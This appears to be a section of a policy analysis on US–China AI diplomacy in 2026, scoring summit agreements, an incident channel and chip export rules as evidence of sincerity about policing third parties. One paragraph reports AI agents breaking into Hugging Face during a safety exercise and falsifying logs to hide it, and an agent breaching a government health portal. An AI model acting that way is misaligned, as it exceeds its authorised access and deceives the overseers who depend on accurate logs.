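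The disagreement would have practical effects as soon as the two governments planned an interdiction. Beijing might want a UN body to approve it, while Washington would probably prefer to act on a bilateral understanding. If either government refused on those grounds, its refusal would be better evidence of which institutions it prefers than of whether it is sincere, as with China's refusal to join the Proliferation Security Initiative.

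### The incident channel

By mid-November the channel appeared in agreements and speeches, but there was no public sign that anyone was using it. On 10 November Bessent said that the two countries were establishing a direct line so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The same day Rubio said officials had spoken "at a technical level" and had nothing to announce. A week later neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

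They had also not defined an incident. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' preview whether the word covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The definition would determine how useful the channel is for joint policing. In an interview with VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A channel limited to accidents would reduce the danger of a mistaken war, while one that also covered attacks would let one government tell the other about a third party.

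The incidents that made the idea urgent came from American companies. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The industry analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger for a warning would be an agent getting into computers in either country without permission.

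Triolo also explained that before either government could warn the other, each would need rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to be shared. The channel would need technical staff. He thinks it could keep working through periods of tension if both sides protect what they learn from it. That condition is demanding, because a warning about an intrusion usually describes a weakness that someone else could exploit.

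The governments confirmed the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, and UDN reported that their teams had been settling the agenda and participants in meetings and online. Bessent had said he expected the session to cover the exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release. The scores here cover moves up to the Shenzhen summit and its immediate aftermath, so they exclude that session.

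### What the two governments have said about non-state actors

Attacks by non-state actors are the part of the agenda closest to joint policing, and officials have mentioned them without committing to anything. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent said after the September summit that future talks could cover protocols for autonomous agents that nobody could control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. This was weaker than his statement in May that the two countries would set up a protocol.

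The closest Chinese wording is Xi's remark about misuse and abuse. It could cover a criminal group, a foreign government or an American company, and Beijing has not said which. In Geneva the Americans had named China as a possible misuser, so the two governments may both oppose "misuse" while each is thinking of the other.

Both governments have been more definite about older kinds of third party. Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation with the United States against drugs and against telephone and online fraud had produced good results (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The same week, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration agreeing to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. This commits them only to talk, but it names a class of third-party projects that all three oppose,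 which no US–China text on AI has yet done.

The drug cooperation suggests that the two governments can keep an enforcement agreement going through a change of president and a tariff war. Trump cites a 97 per cent fall in fentanyl reaching the United States by sea as proof that the cooperation works, but that figure is weak evidence of Chinese effort because most fentanyl enters by land from Mexico.

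### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and he called this one of the main achievements of the trip. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement.

According to China's published account, Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. He did not limit this to weapons, and the account does not record Trump agreeing to it. The White House had not yet issued its own summary when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly after the meeting.

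Bessent described the agreement in two ways in the same interview, as quoted by The Straits Times. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An AI system that chose its own targets after a general had approved the operation would satisfy the second version but might break the first. This ambiguity would leave a government plenty of room to evade the understanding, and its rival could not cite a written text.

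Trump's own remarks were mixed. He told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety. Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that they would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when officials would negotiate them. A Chinese analyst would learn little from any one of these statements, but together they suggest that Trump likes the idea of managing AI with Xi and has not decided what it should involve.

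### Scoring the cooperative moves

The table includes the fentanyl agreement for comparison because it scores above zero on all three questions.

| Move | Would an insincere state have refused? | What did it cost? | Did it concern third parties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, 2023: agreement to hold AI talks | 0. Both leaders wanted calmer relations | 0. A promise to meet | 0. AI risk in general |
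| Woodside, 2023: fentanyl agreement | 1. China also wanted the restrictions on its institute lifted | 1. Some exports for China, a sanction for the United States | 2. Private chemical traders |
| Geneva, 2024: the talks | 0. Beijing could complain about chips, and Washington could watch for information | 0. Officials' time | 0. Misuse came up, with China as the named example |
| Lima, 2024: human control of nuclear weapons | 1 for China, which had avoided nuclear talks. 0 for the United States, which repeated its own policy | 0. Neither had planned otherwise | 0. Only the two governments' own weapons |
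| Beijing, May 2026: agreement on a dialogue | 0. Refusing would have looked worse | 0. A promise to meet | 1. Bessent spoke of non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026: dialogue and incident channel | 0. A channel exposes nothing until someone uses it | 0. No staff or duties announced | 1. Xi spoke of misuse, Bessent of non-state actors |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: human control of military decisions | 0. Unwritten, undefined and impossible to check | 0. Neither side has named a system it would give up | 0. Only the two governments' own forces |

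US and Chinese officials who did not meet in 2025 now do, so the record is friendlier than the scores suggest. But almost none of this friendliness helps distinguish sincere governments from insincere ones, which is what matters under the theory. The agreements to talk also count as one piece of evidence because they share a motive, which was to make a summit look successful.

### Moves that point the other way

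Unfriendly moves need the same scrutiny, except that the first question becomes whether a sincere state would have avoided the move. A score of 2 would then be strong evidence of insincerity. Cost still matters because a government that accepts losses to do something unfriendly probably wants it badly.

Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Beijing has reason to notice that Washington has announced new restrictions close to summits. It tightened the controls four weeks before the Woodside meeting. It blacklisted another 140 companies, most of them Chinese, about two weeks after the Lima statement, and China banned exports of several critical minerals to the United States the next day. Washington issued its latest rule three days before the Shenzhen summit, although Xiao had asked both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before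 a dialogue.

These controls show that Washington wants to stay ahead, but not that it would exploit Chinese enforcement against a third party. Trump has also loosened them in places, allowing licensed sales of Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip, though Bessent says China has ordered few. Trump put off tougher limits before his trip to China, telling reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there."

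The rule of 16 November 2026 deserves a higher score because it reaches into third countries. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

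Joint policing would need a power very like this one, so how Washington uses it matters. So far the rule treats Chinese customers as dangerous and American landlords as safe. A government sincerely worried about dangerous projects would have some reason to ask what the customer was doing, whoever owned the building. Still, a sincere government that was also competing with China might well have written the same rule, and Washington did accept some friction with five friendly countries.

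On 20 November, Trump announced a plan to stop American companies from building data centres abroad. The plan could do more lasting damage to joint policing, even though he aimed it at jobs and investment. If those companies left, a dangerous developer in a friendly country would rent computing power from somebody else, possibly a Chinese firm, and Washington would lose its best means of stopping that developer.

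Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that shortly before the summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Any government that believed this would complain, so the memo is not evidence of whether the United States is sincere. If the accusation is true and Beijing encouraged the copying, that is some evidence that China would behave as a harvester in joint operations. But Chinese companies have commercial reasons to copy, and the word "entities" doesn't specify whether Beijing was involved.

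In June 2026 foreign users lost access to some of Anthropic's models, and the restrictions on Mythos 5 were still in force in July. Anthropic already refused to serve China, so most of those affected lived elsewhere, including in allied countries. Beijing could reasonably read the suspension as hoarding. It also kept a dangerous tool away from foreign criminals, though it did some harm to an American company and US allies. Washington would have had reason to do it whether or not it was sincere about policing third parties.

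Neither government has offered to slow its own development. Trump says "whoever wins SI wins", and he has promised to oppose anything that would stifle the technology. Xi calls for human control and safety, but in August 2025 Beijing issued a plan to have AI devices and agents in use across more than 70 per cent of key sectors by 2027. These positions are compatible with policing others, because a government determined to stay ahead has its own reason to stop newcomers.

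| Move | Would a sincere state have avoided it? | What did it cost the sender? | Did it concern third parties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip controls, 2022–2025 | 0. Competing with China is compatible with policing others | 1. Lost sales | 0. Aimed at China |
| Chip rule of November 2026 | 1. The exemption favours American companies | 1. Lost sales and friction with five countries | 1. It covers third countries, but because of their Chinese customers |
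| American accusation of copying | 0. Any government that believed it would complain | 0. A memo | 0. |
| The copying itself, if Beijing encouraged it | 1. It fits a harvester | 0. Copying saves money | 0. |
| Suspension of foreign access to Anthropic models, 2026 | 0. Caution and hoarding would look the same | 1. Foreign customers and some goodwill | 1. It kept the models from foreign groups |
| Refusals to slow development | 0. A racer may still want newcomers stopped | 0. | 0. |

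A rough calculation shows that the whole record should have changed trust only a little. Suppose that Washington's trust in Beijing was 0.20 before Woodside, and that a sincere China was 1.2 times as likely as an insincere one to sign the Lima statement. If the other friendly moves were equally likely from both types, Washington's trust should have risen only to 0.23. Suppose that Beijing's trust in Washington also started at 0.20, and that Beijing thought a sincere Washington had a 60 per cent chance of writing the November chip rule with its exemption and an insincere one an 80 per cent chance. Beijing's trust should then have fallen to 0.16. These guesses could be quite wrong without bringing either government's trust near the 0.50 it would need.

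### How much further the relationship could go

Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US–China relations allow. He thinks cooperation is hard because China, though behind the United States, is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue can help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

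His argument is strongest against limits on the two countries' own AI, where any concession could lose one of them the lead. It is weaker against policing third parties. Neither government would fall behind by closing a criminal group's operation, and a newcomer that threatened both would be worst for whichever country was ahead.

Cui Fan, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He may well be right, and a government can sincerely want both. But Beijing has less reason to police third parties if it expects each success to protect an American lead, so Washington would have to offer something that mattered to China, such as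 action against groups that attack Chinese targets.

Others think Washington is too divided to be a partner. Bessent has complained publicly that the Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, has been slow to restrict sales of some Nvidia chips. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Beijing did not know whom it could talk to. The Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress on 3 November adds to that doubt. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University is more confident that Trump's approach will survive the election. He wants working teams on both sides to put the leaders' understandings into practice, which the scores also suggest is missing.

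### The next moves that would score highest

Washington's strongest move would be to use the November chip rule against an American company. Officials could pick one of the company's data centres in Malaysia or Brazil where a dangerous developer with no ties to China rents computing power, and withdraw the exemption until the company drops that customer. Making a home company drop a dangerous customer in a friendly country was already the most informative of the domestic measures, and this version would score 2 for sincerity, 1 for cost and 2 for third parties. Beijing could match it in a country close to China.

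Fraud gives Beijing a good opportunity to show sincerity, since Xi has already praised cooperation against it. China has helped to close many online-fraud compounds in South-East Asia, but American critics accuse it of going mainly after those that target Chinese citizens. If Beijing used its influence to shut down an AI-run operation that defrauded only Americans, and whose owners had friends among local officials, self-interest would be hard to see as the motive. That would also score 2 for sincerity, 1 for cost and 2 for third parties. Washington could reply by acting against a gang in an allied country whose victims were all Chinese.

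The easiest of the three moves could go through the incident channel. One government would warn the other, before the news became public, that a group outside both countries had stolen a model from one of its own companies. An insincere government would be tempted to hide the theft but might still report it if it needed help recovering the model, so the move scores only 1 for sincerity, 1 for cost and 2 for third parties. Either government would first need the rule Triolo describes, which would require its companies to report such thefts.
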